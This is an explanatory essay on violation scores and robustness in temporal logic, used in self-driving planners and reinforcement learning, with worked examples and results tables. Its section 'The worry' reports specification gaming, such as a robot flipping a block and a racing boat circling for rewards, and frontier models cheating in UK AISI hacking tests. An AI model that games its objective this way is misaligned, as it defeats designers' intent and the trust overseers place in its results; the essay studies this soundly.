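# Degree-of-violation scores for rules, and how AI systems game them

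## Rules, scores and optimizers

A degree-of-violation score measures how badly a system's behaviour breaks a rule. Zero means full compliance, and larger numbers mean worse breaches. Engineers who build self-driving cars use such scores to compare possible manoeuvres. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, turn them into training signals. Developers of language models do something similar when they grade answers against lists of weighted criteria. A simple verdict of "kept" or "broken" often gives a planner or a learning algorithm too little information. But a system that optimizes a score can improve it while continuing to break the rule.

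### One rule, two readings

Drivers in Britain should leave at least 2 metres when they pass a pedestrian walking in the road, under Rule 163 in The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*. To check a simplified version of this rule, "stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians", a computer needs a trace, which is the recorded sequence of the system's states over one run. For this rule, only one quantity in each state matters, the distance $d$ to the nearest pedestrian. A car that logs $d$ once a second might produce the trace 5.0, 3.1, 1.6, 2.4, 4.0 metres.

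Read as a yes-or-no test, the rule returns "true" if every entry in the trace is at least 2. This trace fails because its third entry is 1.6. It would also fail if that entry were 1.99 or 0.1, so the test returns the same answer for a slight violation as for a near collision.

A score replaces the question "is $d$ at least 2?" with "how far does $d$ fall short of 2?". The shortfall at each moment is $\max(0, 2-d)$, and the largest shortfall in the trace can serve as the violation score. The three traces score 0.4, 0.01 and 1.9. Any trace that keeps the rule scores exactly 0, so the score still shows whether the rule was broken. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as simply a function from possible outcomes to non-negative numbers, with zero for compliance. A related measure, robustness, is a signed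 number that also records the margin by which a compliant trace kept the rule.

Real scores involve more choices than the toy version. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) expresses "maintain clearance with pedestrians" as both a yes-or-no statement and a score. The yes-or-no statement requires a distance of 1 metre plus 0.067 metres for every metre per second of speed, or 1.40 metres at 6 metres per second. If a car at that speed passes a pedestrian at 0.90 metres, it falls 0.50 metres short. The paper's score divides this shortfall by the clearance required at the car's top speed (1.67 metres), squares the result, takes the highest value over the trace, averages over all pedestrians and takes the square root. With one pedestrian on the road, the score is 0.30. If there is a second pedestrian, whom the car passes with plenty of room,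 the same near miss scores 0.21. The yes-or-no verdict is the same, and the rule doesn't determine which score is right.

### Rules about time

The pedestrian rule implicitly applies at every moment. Temporal logic is a formal language for stating such timing conditions explicitly. Amir Pnueli proposed its best-known form, linear temporal logic, in 1977 for checking computer programs. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same ideas to real-valued measurements such as distance and speed, and adds time limits.

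"Always" has the symbol $G$, for "globally". The formula $G(d \ge 2)$ holds if the distance is at least 2 at every moment of the trace. "Eventually" has the symbol $F$, for "finally". The formula $F(\text{at goal})$ holds if the car reaches its goal at some moment, and $F_{[0,30]}(\text{at goal})$ holds if it does so within 30 seconds.

"Until" links two conditions. A driver must stay behind the stop line unless the light is green, and a first attempt at formalizing this rule is $(\text{behind line})\ U\ (\text{green})$, which requires the car to stay behind the line up to the moment the light turns green. The standard definition also requires the second condition to come true at some point, so a car waiting at a light stuck on red violates the formula without breaking any traffic law. Logicians use "weak until", which drops this requirement, for such cases.

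Implication, "if A then B", expresses rules that apply only in certain circumstances. For example, the Highway Code requires drivers to give way once a pedestrian has moved onto a zebra crossing. This rule can be written as $G(\text{pedestrian on crossing} \Rightarrow \text{car gives way})$. In logic, "if A then B" means "not A, or B", so a trace on which nobody steps onto a crossing satisfies the rule however the car behaves.

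Formulas can be combined freely. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse robot that must reach a target $g$ and never hit an obstacle $o$. The paper writes this as "eventually $g$ and always not $o$", or $F g \wedge G \neg o$.

### What a learning system maximizes

In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy, which maps situations to actions. After each action, the system receives a reward, a number computed by a formula the designer chose. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted so that a reward arriving after $t$ steps is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later. Because chance affects each run, one policy can produce many different traces. The learning algorithm looks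 for the policy with the highest expected return, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, which is the average return over those traces, weighted by their probability.

Both features of this objective are a slightly poor fit for rules. Discounting makes a late arrival worth less than a prompt one, whereas both satisfy $F(\text{at goal})$ equally. Averaging lets good runs offset bad ones. Suppose a car's reward is its margin over the 2-metre limit, positive or negative. A policy that always passes at 2.1 metres keeps the rule every time and averages 0.1. A policy that passes at 1.9 metres in nine runs out of ten, and at 12 metres in the tenth, averages 0.91 but breaks the rule in 90% of its runs. Because of this danger, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, maximize the probability of keeping the rule and use average robustness only as an additional measure.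 A violation score that stops at zero prevents this particular trade-off, since passing with extra room adds no reward.

### Why grade a rule at all

A yes-or-no reward for keeping the rule gives the system no information about its progress, though it might seem safer given such complications. Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that a robot that has to get from A to B within a fixed number of steps receives nothing until it reaches B. It may wander for a very long time before it receives any reward. Researchers call such rewards sparse, and according to *Do It for HER* (2026), goals written as logical formulas tend to produce them by definition. In *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation*, Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025) describe the resulting learning problem as extremely difficult. They add that denser rewards based on rules of thumb can speed up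 learning but, without careful design, compromise the objective.

The benefit of grading depends heavily on the task. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) wrote temporal logic rules for twelve standard test environments and derived both a yes-or-no reward and a graded reward for each. In Cartpole, where the system balances a pole on a moving cart, the yes-or-no condition "balanced" holds while the pole leans less than 0.209 radians, about 12 degrees. The graded version falls steadily from 1 for an upright pole to 0 at that limit. They trained systems on each reward and judged them by a separate measure of task completion that was not used in training.

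| Environment | Yes-or-no reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-link arm) | 4.84% | 94.77% |
| Pendulum (swing up and balance) | 45.03% | 72.11% |
| Cartpole | 30.92% | 33.34% |
| Island Navigation (grid world) | 76.37% | 76.72% |
| Frozen Lake (grid world) | 62.16% | 58.96% |

The graded reward's advantage is enormous on Acrobot but slight in most of the small grid worlds. On Frozen Lake the yes-or-no reward did better, although Adalat and Belardinelli describe their graded rewards as consistently matching or beating the alternative. They plausibly attribute the weak results to the fact that distance to the goal ignores obstacles, so a reward for getting closer can draw the system into unhelpful parts of the map. The comparison also somewhat favors the graded reward, at least in Cartpole, where the completion measure averages position and balance, the same two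 quantities used to compute that reward. This overlap can hardly account for a result like Acrobot's.

Grading is also useful when no available action keeps every rule. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car behind a broken-down vehicle. The car can stay in its lane or make progress, but not both. Xiao and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a pedestrian walks into the lane and the car cannot avoid a collision, stay in its lane and drive above the minimum speed all at once. A check that joins those rules with "and" returns false for every manoeuvre, so it gives no basis for preferring a swerve to a collision.

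Ranking the rules by importance solves part of this without scoring how badly each one is broken. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) describes a way to find a trajectory that satisfies the most important parts of a specification when no trajectory can satisfy all of it. But ranking can't settle the choice when every option breaks the same top rule. In the scheme that Censi and colleagues developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars, no problem counts as infeasible. When every outcome is catastrophic, the car still has to take the least catastrophic one, so the planner needs to measure how badly each option breaks the rules.

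Some breaches of a rule are worse than others, even when the rule conflicts with no other. Censi and colleagues consider a speed limit of 45 km/h. A flat penalty of 1 for any excess is the same at 46 km/h as at 90, so once the car has gone over the limit, the penalty gives it no further reason to slow down. They suggest scoring the breach by the time spent above the limit, or by that time multiplied by how far the top speed exceeded the limit. By the second measure, ten seconds above the limit scores 50 with a peak of 50 km/h and 450 with a peak of 90. For a collision with a person that the car cannot avoid, they propose scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that braking before the impact still lowers the score.

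Some researchers don't want this flexibility for safety rules. Adalat and Belardinelli's design gives a system that breaks a safety rule a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the run, so a car that runs a red light cannot make up the lost reward by driving well afterwards. However, the reward also gives the car no incentive to limit the damage after the breach.

### The worry

An optimizer, whether a planner that compares manoeuvres or an algorithm that adjusts a policy, searches for whatever improves its score, including behaviour its designer never imagined. If a car's violation score counts the seconds it spends within 2 metres of a pedestrian, the car can lower the score by driving past faster. This is specification gaming, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines as behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without bringing about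 the outcome its designer intended. In one of its examples, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the robot flipped the red block over. In another, a boat in a racing game earned intermediate rewards for hitting green blocks along the course, and it circled, hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race. A better optimizer can make gaming worse, because it may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would have missed. Related shortcuts are common in current systems. All five frontier models in a set of hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) took banned shortcuts, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and AISI itself warns that more capable models could find unforeseen ways to cheat.

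Whether a graded score is worth that risk depends on several questions, some mathematical and some empirical. What can a violation score measure, and what does it leave out? How does temporal logic compute a margin for a rule with many parts, and what changes when an average or a smooth function replaces the worst case? When the score is used as a reward, where exactly does the highest-scoring behaviour break the rule? Which failures should count as gaming? What happened when driving benchmarks and language-model training relied on graded rules, and how well have priorities, pass-or-fail gates and limits held up against an optimizer?

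## What a violation score can measure

Censi and colleagues require only that a rule assign a non-negative number to every outcome, with zero for compliance. An outcome is the whole course of events, including the movements of every other road user. They write that "any scalar function will do", and an engineer can derive one from first principles or fit one to data. Someone therefore has to decide which of two breaches is worse, because the text of a rule rarely settles that.

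A published score can fail even the requirement that it be zero when the rule is followed. In Xiao and colleagues' work on rule-based control, the rule "drive smoothly" sets upper limits on forward and sideways acceleration. As printed, its score is positive while the car stays below those limits and zero once it exceeds both. This is presumably a sign error, but minimizing the printed formula would favor rough driving.

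### One speed limit, several scores

For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring either the time above the limit or that time multiplied by the largest excess. The two formulas can rank the same pair of drives differently. Suppose, in an example not from their paper, that a car must cover 10 km in 12 minutes. It has to average 50 km/h, so it can't keep to the limit. It could drive at a steady 50, or it could drive at 45 and make up the time in one burst at 150. Twelve minutes at 45 km/h cover 9 km, which is 1 km short. Each hour at 150 instead of 45 adds 105 km, so the burst has to last 1/105 of an hour, or 34.3 seconds (ignoring the time needed to speed up and slow down).

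| Score | Steady 50 km/h | 45 km/h with a burst at 150 | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest excess (km/h) | 5 | 105 | Steady |
| Time above the limit (seconds) | 720 | 34.3 | Burst |
| Share of time above the limit | 100% | 4.8% | Burst |
| Number of offences | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Time × largest excess | 3,600 | 3,600 | Tie |
| Time × squared excess | 18,000 | 378,000 | Steady |
| Energy transferred to people, if the car hits nobody | 0 | 0 | Tie |

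When violations are scored by duration, the burst scores 21 times better than the steady drive. A faster burst would score even better, limited only by the car's top speed. At 200 km/h, 23 seconds would be enough.

The scores tie at 3,600 because excess speed multiplied by time is the extra distance covered, and any burst at a constant speed has to make up the same missing kilometre. The product is the same for a burst at 60 km/h as for one at 150. It also has a gap, because it uses only the peak speed. A car that spends a minute at 50 km/h and one further second at 90 scores 61 × 45 = 2,745. It would get the same score if it drove at 90 for all 61 seconds, so once it has reached 90, slowing to 50 doesn't lower the score.

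Squaring the excess breaks the tie in favor of the steady drive. The speed-limit score of Xiao and colleagues divides the excess by the car's top speed, squares the result, averages it over the trip and takes the square root. The burst scores 4.6 times as high as the steady drive. With a fixed distance and deadline, a constant speed always gives the lowest score. This fits the physics of a crash reasonably well, since a car at 150 km/h has nine times the kinetic energy it has at 50.

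The drawback of squaring is that small violations go almost unpenalized. Suppose a car gains $b$ for each unit of violation $s$ and incurs a penalty of $\rho s^2$. Its net gain, $bs - \rho s^2$, is highest at $s = b/(2\rho)$, which is above zero however large the designer makes $\rho$. With a penalty of $\rho s$, the best violation is zero once $\rho$ exceeds $b$. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) accept this drawback in their controller for self-driving cars because squared penalties made the underlying solver markedly more reliable. They note that the controller settles just short of full compliance even with its safety rules. In simulation it stayed on the drivable surface in 97.9% of time steps, against 100% for the recorded human drivers. Squaring probably doesn't explain all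 of that gap, which they attribute to the scenes where the controller strayed furthest from the human's path.

### From one moment to a whole trip

A trip contains many moments and often many pedestrians, so a score also needs a way to combine them. Xiao and colleagues do this in three stages, each of which produces a number between 0 and 1. The instantaneous score $\varrho_i(t)$ measures how badly the car breaks the rule at time $t$ with respect to one "instance" $i$, such as a particular pedestrian or a lane boundary. The instance score $\rho_i$ combines all the moments of the trip for that instance. The total score $P$ combines the instances. For $n$ pedestrians, the clearance score described earlier breaks down into

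$$\varrho_i(t) = \max\left(0, \frac{c(t) - d_i(t)}{c_{\max}}\right)^2, \qquad \rho_i = \max_t \varrho_i(t), \qquad P = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \rho_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to pedestrian $i$, $c(t)$ the clearance required at the car's current speed and $c_{\max}$ the clearance required at its top speed.

Each stage of the calculation loses information. Taking the maximum over time ignores duration, so a car that stays half a metre too close for a minute scores the same as one that does so for half a second. For speed limits and lane keeping, the paper averages over time instead, so the same offence scores half as much on a trip four times as long. Averaging over pedestrians dilutes a single bad case, which is why the earlier near miss scored 0.30 with one pedestrian on the road and only 0.21 with two. The definition also allows a sum, which would avoid this dilution, but then a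 car would score worse on a busy street than on a quiet one for driving equally close to each person.

Adding the totals together is risky, even though they all run from 0 to 1. One of the paper's test scenes contains a moving car, two parked cars and two pedestrians. A trajectory that the researchers drew by hand scored 0.01 for pedestrian clearance, 0.23 for lane keeping and 0.22 for clearance from moving vehicles, or 0.46 in all. The planner's own trajectory broke only the minimum speed limit, but scored 0.646 for it, so simple addition would favor the hand-drawn trajectory. The pedestrian breach was tiny, about 2 centimetres if it involved only one of the two pedestrians. But the hand-drawn trajectory would still have the lower sum if the car had passed that pedestrian almost half a metre too close. Xiao and colleagues instead rank the rules by priority, which favors the planner's slow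 trajectory.

### Harm to people

Clearance and speed are stand-ins for harm. A longer paper from the same group, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021), points out that a car that always keeps its clearance rules will have no collisions, but breaking one doesn't necessarily cause a collision. For unavoidable collisions, Censi and colleagues propose measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, which is much closer to the harm itself. But by this measure, a car that races past a school without hitting anyone has a perfect score. To account for that risk, a planner would have to estimate the harm that might have followed, and the score would be only as good as those estimates.

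A harm score also does not identify who is at fault. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues scored a collision by their car's expected speed on impact. They gave the planner false input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, both approaching at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and, with its braking capped at 3.5 metres per second squared, needed 12.9 metres to stop, so it could not avoid a crash.

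When all collisions counted alike, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving gave the car more distance to brake and so lowered the impact speed. When the researchers ranked collisions for which the car would be at fault above those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic. The impact-speed score worked correctly in the first case. Whether the swerve was wrong depends on how much avoiding blame should matter compared with reducing impact speed. Censi and colleagues argue that such questions should be settled through national and global regulation, after public debate, and not by engineers.

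### Counting offences

Counting is easier than measuring, and a count needs no units. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *OVPD*, a Chinese driving challenge in 2025 used one for traffic rules. Their dataset covers twenty teams, whose software drove a real car around a closed proving ground, among simulated traffic, through a chain of 15 scenarios. In each scenario a team started with 10 points for rule compliance and lost one for every violation, down to a minimum of zero:

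$$G_{\text{rule}} = \max(0, 10 - n_{\text{violation}}).$$

This score falls by the same amount for every violation, whether the car runs a red light or stops where it shouldn't, and however large or long the violation is. After ten violations in a scenario, the score is at its minimum. Further violations can't lower it, so it gives no incentive to avoid them.

The floor can rarely have affected scores in the contest. Among the nine teams that completed every scenario, the worst lost about 15 of its 150 compliance points over the whole chain. The weight given to the violation count mattered more. The overall score for a scenario multiplies the square root of an efficiency score, which goes up to 100, by a weighted average of four terms that each go up to 10. Safety makes up half of that average and comfort 30%, while rule compliance and the car's effect on surrounding traffic make up 10% each.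 A car that finishes gets 30 efficiency points plus 70 times the ratio of expected to actual travel time. With full marks for everything else, one violation lowers the overall score by one point out of 100.

Time can easily be worth more than that. In a scenario with an expected time of 40 seconds, a car might need 80 seconds if it waits half a minute at a red light and 50 if it doesn't. With full marks elsewhere, the car that waits scores 80.6. The car that runs the light scores 91.8, unless it leaves the road, it hits something or the safety driver takes over, any of which cuts the safety term to zero.

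This calculation is hypothetical, and nothing in the results suggests that any team ran red lights to save time. But the top two teams' scores show the same trade-off between compliance and speed on a small scale. The winning team scored 89.44 overall with 96 out of 100 for compliance, the equivalent of six violations. The runners-up scored 89.42 with 100 for compliance. They also scored higher on comfort and traffic coordination, but lost because they were slower.

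A team could get a low compliance score without breaking many rules, because a failed scenario evidently counted as zero for compliance as well. No team's compliance score exceeds the percentage of scenarios it completed, and the team that completed 40% of them scored exactly 40. If unfinished scenarios were scored this way, they account for about four-fifths of all the compliance points lost in the contest, and the compliance score is largely a second measure of whether the car completed the scenario.

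### Share of time

A score can also report the fraction of time a system keeps a rule. The same contest graded comfort similarly, by the share of each scenario in which the car exceeded any comfort threshold. Such percentages are easy to read but depend heavily on what the denominator includes.

Hajieghrary and colleagues tested their controller on 150 scenes from recorded traffic, each about 18.7 seconds long, and checked 25 rules ten times a second. Their compliance score for a rule is

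$$c = 100\left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k} \alpha_k \varphi_k\right),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is 1 if the rule applies at step $k$, $\varphi_k$ is 1 if the car breaks it there, and $T$ is the number of all steps in the scene. Steps at which the rule doesn't apply therefore count as compliance. Suppose a pedestrian occupies a crosswalk for one second, or 10 steps out of 187, and the car fails to give way at every one of them. Its score is 94.7%. If the denominator included only the steps at which the rule applied, the score would be 0%.

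The paper acknowledges that a rarely applicable rule scores high almost automatically. It accepts this because it uses the scores only to compare two drivers in the same scene: the controller and a replay of the human who originally drove there. Both face nearly the same situations, so the difference between their scores is meaningful even though neither percentage is an absolute safety rate. This justifies relying on the sign of the difference, but not its size. In the crosswalk example, a car that always gives way and a car that never does are only 5.3 points apart. The comparison is also less reliable if the two drivers' situations diverge, which can happen because the simulated traffic reacts to the car. A planner trained on this score could even improve it by avoiding crosswalks altogether.

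The results show clear signs of the problem. Twelve of the 25 rules, including those on stop signs and crosswalks, have no dedicated term in the controller, yet it scores 98.8% on stop signs and 93.9% on yielding at crosswalks. Hajieghrary and colleagues explain that some rules rarely applied in the chosen scenes, and that the controller satisfied others as a by-product of avoiding collisions and staying on its route. When a rule rarely applied, they add, a high score is weak evidence of what the controller can do. The human drivers score only 55% on sideways clearance, though they presumably didn't drive dangerously for almost half the time. Their score is the share of time they met a strict threshold, so missing it by a centimetre counts the same as missing it by a metre.

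### The pattern over an endless run

All the scores so far need the designer to choose a number, such as a threshold, a unit or a weight. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, grade violations without one. They start from the rule "always $p$", or $Gp$, where $p$ is a yes-or-no condition, and consider a trace that never ends. There is one way to keep the rule and, they argue, four degrees of breaking it. They label each case with four digits that record whether $Gp$, $FGp$, $GFp$ and $Fp$ hold. $FGp$ means that $p$ holds permanently from some point on, $GFp$ that $p$ keeps coming back for ever, and $Fp$ that $p$ holds at least once.

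| Value | What happens to $p$ |
|---|---|
| 1111 | Holds at every step |
| 0111 | Fails, but only finitely many times |
| 0011 | Holds infinitely often and fails infinitely often |
| 0001 | Holds at least once, but only finitely many times |
| 0000 | Never holds |

The logic can distinguish only five cases if the number of steps at which $p$ holds or fails matters but their order does not. We can then rearrange the steps of any endless trace into one of three forms: a finite number $k$ of failures mixed with successes, then unbroken success; endless alternation; or $k$ successes mixed with failures, then unbroken failure. Formulas built from "always" and "eventually" can't distinguish one repetition of a state from several, so all that matters about $k$ is whether it is zero. That splits the first and last forms in two and gives five cases. *Being correct is not enough* (2021) repeats this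 argument in a later treatment of the logic.

These degrees are mainly used in rules of the form "if the environment behaves, the system behaves", such as "if other drivers always keep to their lanes, the car always keeps its distance". In ordinary logic, if one driver strays once, the "if" part is false and the whole rule holds whatever the car does. Tabuada and Neider count the rule as fully satisfied only if the car's part has a value at least as high as the other drivers' part. So if the others stray finitely often, the car may fail to keep its distance only finitely often. If the car does worse than that, the rule takes the value of the car's part, which still reflects how well the car did.

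The scheme has proved easy to extend. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2019) combines it with time limits. For a system that must synchronize at least once in every $k$ steps, the milder breaches are meeting that limit only from some point on, synchronizing infinitely often but with longer gaps, and synchronizing at least once. *Robust Computation Tree Logic* (2022) applies the five values to systems whose future can branch, and *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2023) applies them to settings in which several agents choose strategies.

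For a trip that lasts 12 minutes, though, the scale is too coarse. If the car keeps to the speed limit for ever afterwards, one failure and a million failures both get the value 0111, and so do the steady drive and the burst at 150 km/h. Combining rules doesn't add detail, because the value of "$A$ and $B$" is the lower of the two values, so breaking both rules finitely often scores the same as breaking one finitely often. When $p$ is a simple condition, "eventually $p$" can only get 1111 or 0000. A car that stops a metre short of its destination and a car that never leaves the garage both get 0000. To tell them apart, a score has to use the measured distance, as robustness does in signal temporal logic.

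## Robustness, the margin by which a temporal logic rule holds or fails

The size of a robustness score indicates how far a trace is from the opposite verdict, and a negative sign means that the trace breaks the rule. For the rule "eventually reach the destination zone", a car that stops one metre short of the zone scores −1, and a car that never leaves its garage 8 km away scores −8,000. A car that drives 3 metres into the zone scores 3. If $\rho$ is the robustness, then $\max(0, -\rho)$ is a violation score.

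### From a distance to a formula

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, compare two signals that both satisfy the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One satisfies it comfortably, but the other does so by such a small margin that a little random noise makes it fail. To distinguish such signals, the paper defines a signal's robustness degree as its distance from the nearest signal that gives the opposite result under the rule, where the distance between two signals is the largest gap between them at any moment.

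This definition is hard to use directly because it refers to every signal that might have occurred. Fainekos and Pappas therefore also give a recursive calculation that needs only the formula and the recorded trace. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) adapted this calculation to signal temporal logic. Recent work, such as *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Smith and Leahy, 2026), still uses essentially the same definition.

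The calculation starts from predicates, which compare a measured quantity with a threshold. Any predicate can take the form $f(x) \ge 0$. For "at least 2 metres away", $f$ is $d - 2$. The robustness of a formula at time $t$ is then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(f(x) \ge 0,\ t) &= f(x(t)) \\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\ t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t) \\
\rho(\varphi \wedge \psi,\ t) &= \min(\rho(\varphi, t),\ \rho(\psi, t)) \\
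\rho(\varphi \vee \psi,\ t) &= \max(\rho(\varphi, t),\ \rho(\psi, t)) \\
\rho(G_{[a,b]}\varphi,\ t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t') \\
\rho(F_{[a,b]}\varphi,\ t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t') \\
\rho(\varphi\, U_{[a,b]}\, \psi,\ t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \min\Big(\rho(\psi, t'),\ \min_{t'' \in [t,\,t')} \rho(\varphi, t'')\Big)
\end{aligned}
$$

"Not" flips the sign of the margin. "And" takes the smaller of the two margins, because the combined rule fails if either part fails, and "always" likewise takes the smallest margin over time. "Or" and "eventually" take the largest margin, because only one part or one moment has to satisfy the rule.

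For "$\varphi$ until $\psi$", the formula considers each moment $t'$ at which the switch from $\varphi$ to $\psi$ could happen and takes the lowest of $\psi$'s margin at that moment and $\varphi$'s margins at all earlier moments. The overall margin is the highest of these values. Papers differ slightly over the endpoints. Fainekos and Pappas, for instance, don't require $\varphi$ to hold at the starting moment.

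### One trace by hand

The car from the first section logged its distance $d$ to a pedestrian once a second. Suppose it also logged its speed $v$ and its position $p$ along the road, measured from the pedestrian. The car must always stay at least 2 metres from the pedestrian, and it must drive at 10 km/h or less until it is at least 1 metre past them.

| | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
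| Distance $d$ (metres) | 5.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Margin $d - 2$ | 3.0 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Speed $v$ (km/h) | 8 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Margin $10 - v$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Position $p$ (metres) | −4.7 | −2.7 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Margin $p - 1$ | −5.7 | −3.7 | −1.0 | 0.8 | 2.7 |

The distance rule scores −0.4, the lowest margin in its row. The "until" rule has five possible switching moments. The car has not yet passed the pedestrian at 0, 1 or 2 seconds, so those moments give −5.7, −3.7 and −1.0. At 3 seconds the position margin is 0.8 and the lowest earlier speed margin is 1, which gives 0.8. At 4 seconds the position margin is 2.7 and the lowest earlier speed margin is still 1, which gives 1. The highest of the five is 1, so the car keeps this rule with a margin of 1. Joining the two rules with "and" gives min(−0.4, 1) = −0.4.

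The calculation has compared 0.8 metres with 1 km/h and chosen the larger number. The formulas contain nothing to prevent this.

### What the sign and the size guarantee

Robustness is sound, meaning that a trace with a positive score keeps the rule and a trace with a negative score breaks it. Fainekos and Pappas leave zero undecided. Donzé and Maler count zero as satisfied, which can't be right for every formula. At a distance of exactly 2 metres, "at least 2 metres" and its negation both score zero, but only one of them is true. Soundness also depends on how the margins are combined. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2016) averages over time instead of taking the minimum, so a positive score no longer guarantees compliance.

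If a trace scores $r$, every trace whose predicate values all stay within $|r|$ of the original's gets the same verdict. In the example above, sensor errors of less than 0.4 metres and 0.4 km/h could not have made a compliant drive look like the violation in the log.

But $|\rho|$ is only a lower bound on the true distance to the opposite verdict. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 under the rule "always between −1 and 2, or between −2 and 1". The ranges are like two overlapping lanes, measured in metres, with a car at 0 that may use either. The car is 1 metre from the nearest edge of each lane, so "or" returns max(1, 1) = 1. If the car drifts 1.5 metres to the right, it leaves only one of the lanes and still obeys the rule, which it breaks only after drifting 2 metres. The score is too low because the recursion measures each lane separately and never combines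 them.

The rule "$x \ge 0$ or $x \le 0$" is an extreme case because nothing can break it. The true distance to a violation is infinite, yet a car scores 0 at $x = 0$ and 5 at $x = 5$, so an optimizer would steer away from $x = 0$ for no reason. Rewriting the overlapping lanes as one range from −2 to 2 gives the correct margin of 2. Two formulas with the same meaning can therefore have different scores.

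Breaches can look smaller than they are for a similar reason. Suppose a robot at (−3, −4) must keep both coordinates at zero or above. Joining the two conditions with "and" gives a score of −4, but the nearest permitted point is 5 metres away. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the score is exact for a compliant trace if the rule uses only "and" and "always", and for a violating trace if it uses only "or" and "eventually". (In both cases, "not" may apply only to single predicates.) A typical safety rule uses "and" and "always", so its score is more trustworthy as a safety margin than as a measure of violation.

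### Margin in time

These margins are based on measured values, so they can miss how close a system came to missing a deadline. Suppose a car must reach its destination zone within 30 seconds. A car that reaches the middle of the zone after 10 seconds has the same robustness as one that reaches it after 29.9. But if the zone is so small that the late car enters it only at the last moment, a delay of 0.2 seconds would make that car break the rule.

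Donzé and Maler define time robustness, which measures how far events could shift, later or earlier, without changing the verdict. They replace the margin of each predicate with how long the predicate has already had its current truth value, or how long it will keep it. This duration is negative if the predicate is false. The rules for "not", "and" and "until" stay the same.

*Time Robustness for Point-Based Semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (Silvetti, Compagnucci and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of time robustness for logs of separate events, where the arithmetic is simplest. Suppose a nurse must measure a patient's blood pressure between 10 and 20 minutes after an injection. Readings after 11, 15 and 17 minutes all comply, with time margins of 1, 5 and 3 minutes. Silvetti and colleagues prove that this measure is sound too. The verdict also can't change if the errors in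 the recorded times add up to less than the margin.

Maximizing only the margin in space does not reward a planner for arriving early. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) points out that *Robust Satisfaction* did not use time robustness to design controllers, and then develops it for that purpose. The two margins also trade off against each other. If we require the car to be 3 metres inside the zone and not just at its edge, it gets there later and has less time to spare.

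### Units decide which part counts

Suppose a car must keep its speed under 120 km/h and its engine under 4,500 revolutions per minute (rpm). Two runs break this rule.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 125 km/h | 121 km/h |
| Engine | 4,000 rpm | 4,510 rpm |
| Speed margin | −5 | −1 |
| Engine margin in rpm | 500 | −10 |
| Robustness with the engine in rpm | −5 | −10 |
| Robustness with the engine in thousands of rpm | −5 | −1 |

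Run A scores better than run B when the engine margin is in rpm, but worse when it is in thousands of rpm. Both runs break the rule in either unit, because changing the unit multiplies a margin by a positive number and does not change its sign. The change affects only how the runs rank, but an optimizer uses that ranking.

Engineers meet this problem when they search for counterexamples, which is called falsification. A tool feeds a simulated system many input patterns, such as throttle and brake, and adjusts them to push robustness below zero. Robustness still typically guides these tools, according to the *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* on their annual competition (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026).

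In *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) call the effect of units the scale problem. One of their rules requires a simulated car to keep its speed under 135 and its engine under 4,780 rpm for 30 seconds. The car can break the speed limit but not the engine limit. They multiplied both the speed signal and the speed limit by various factors, which does not change the rule's meaning. They then ran both the standard tool Breach and their own method 30 times on each version.

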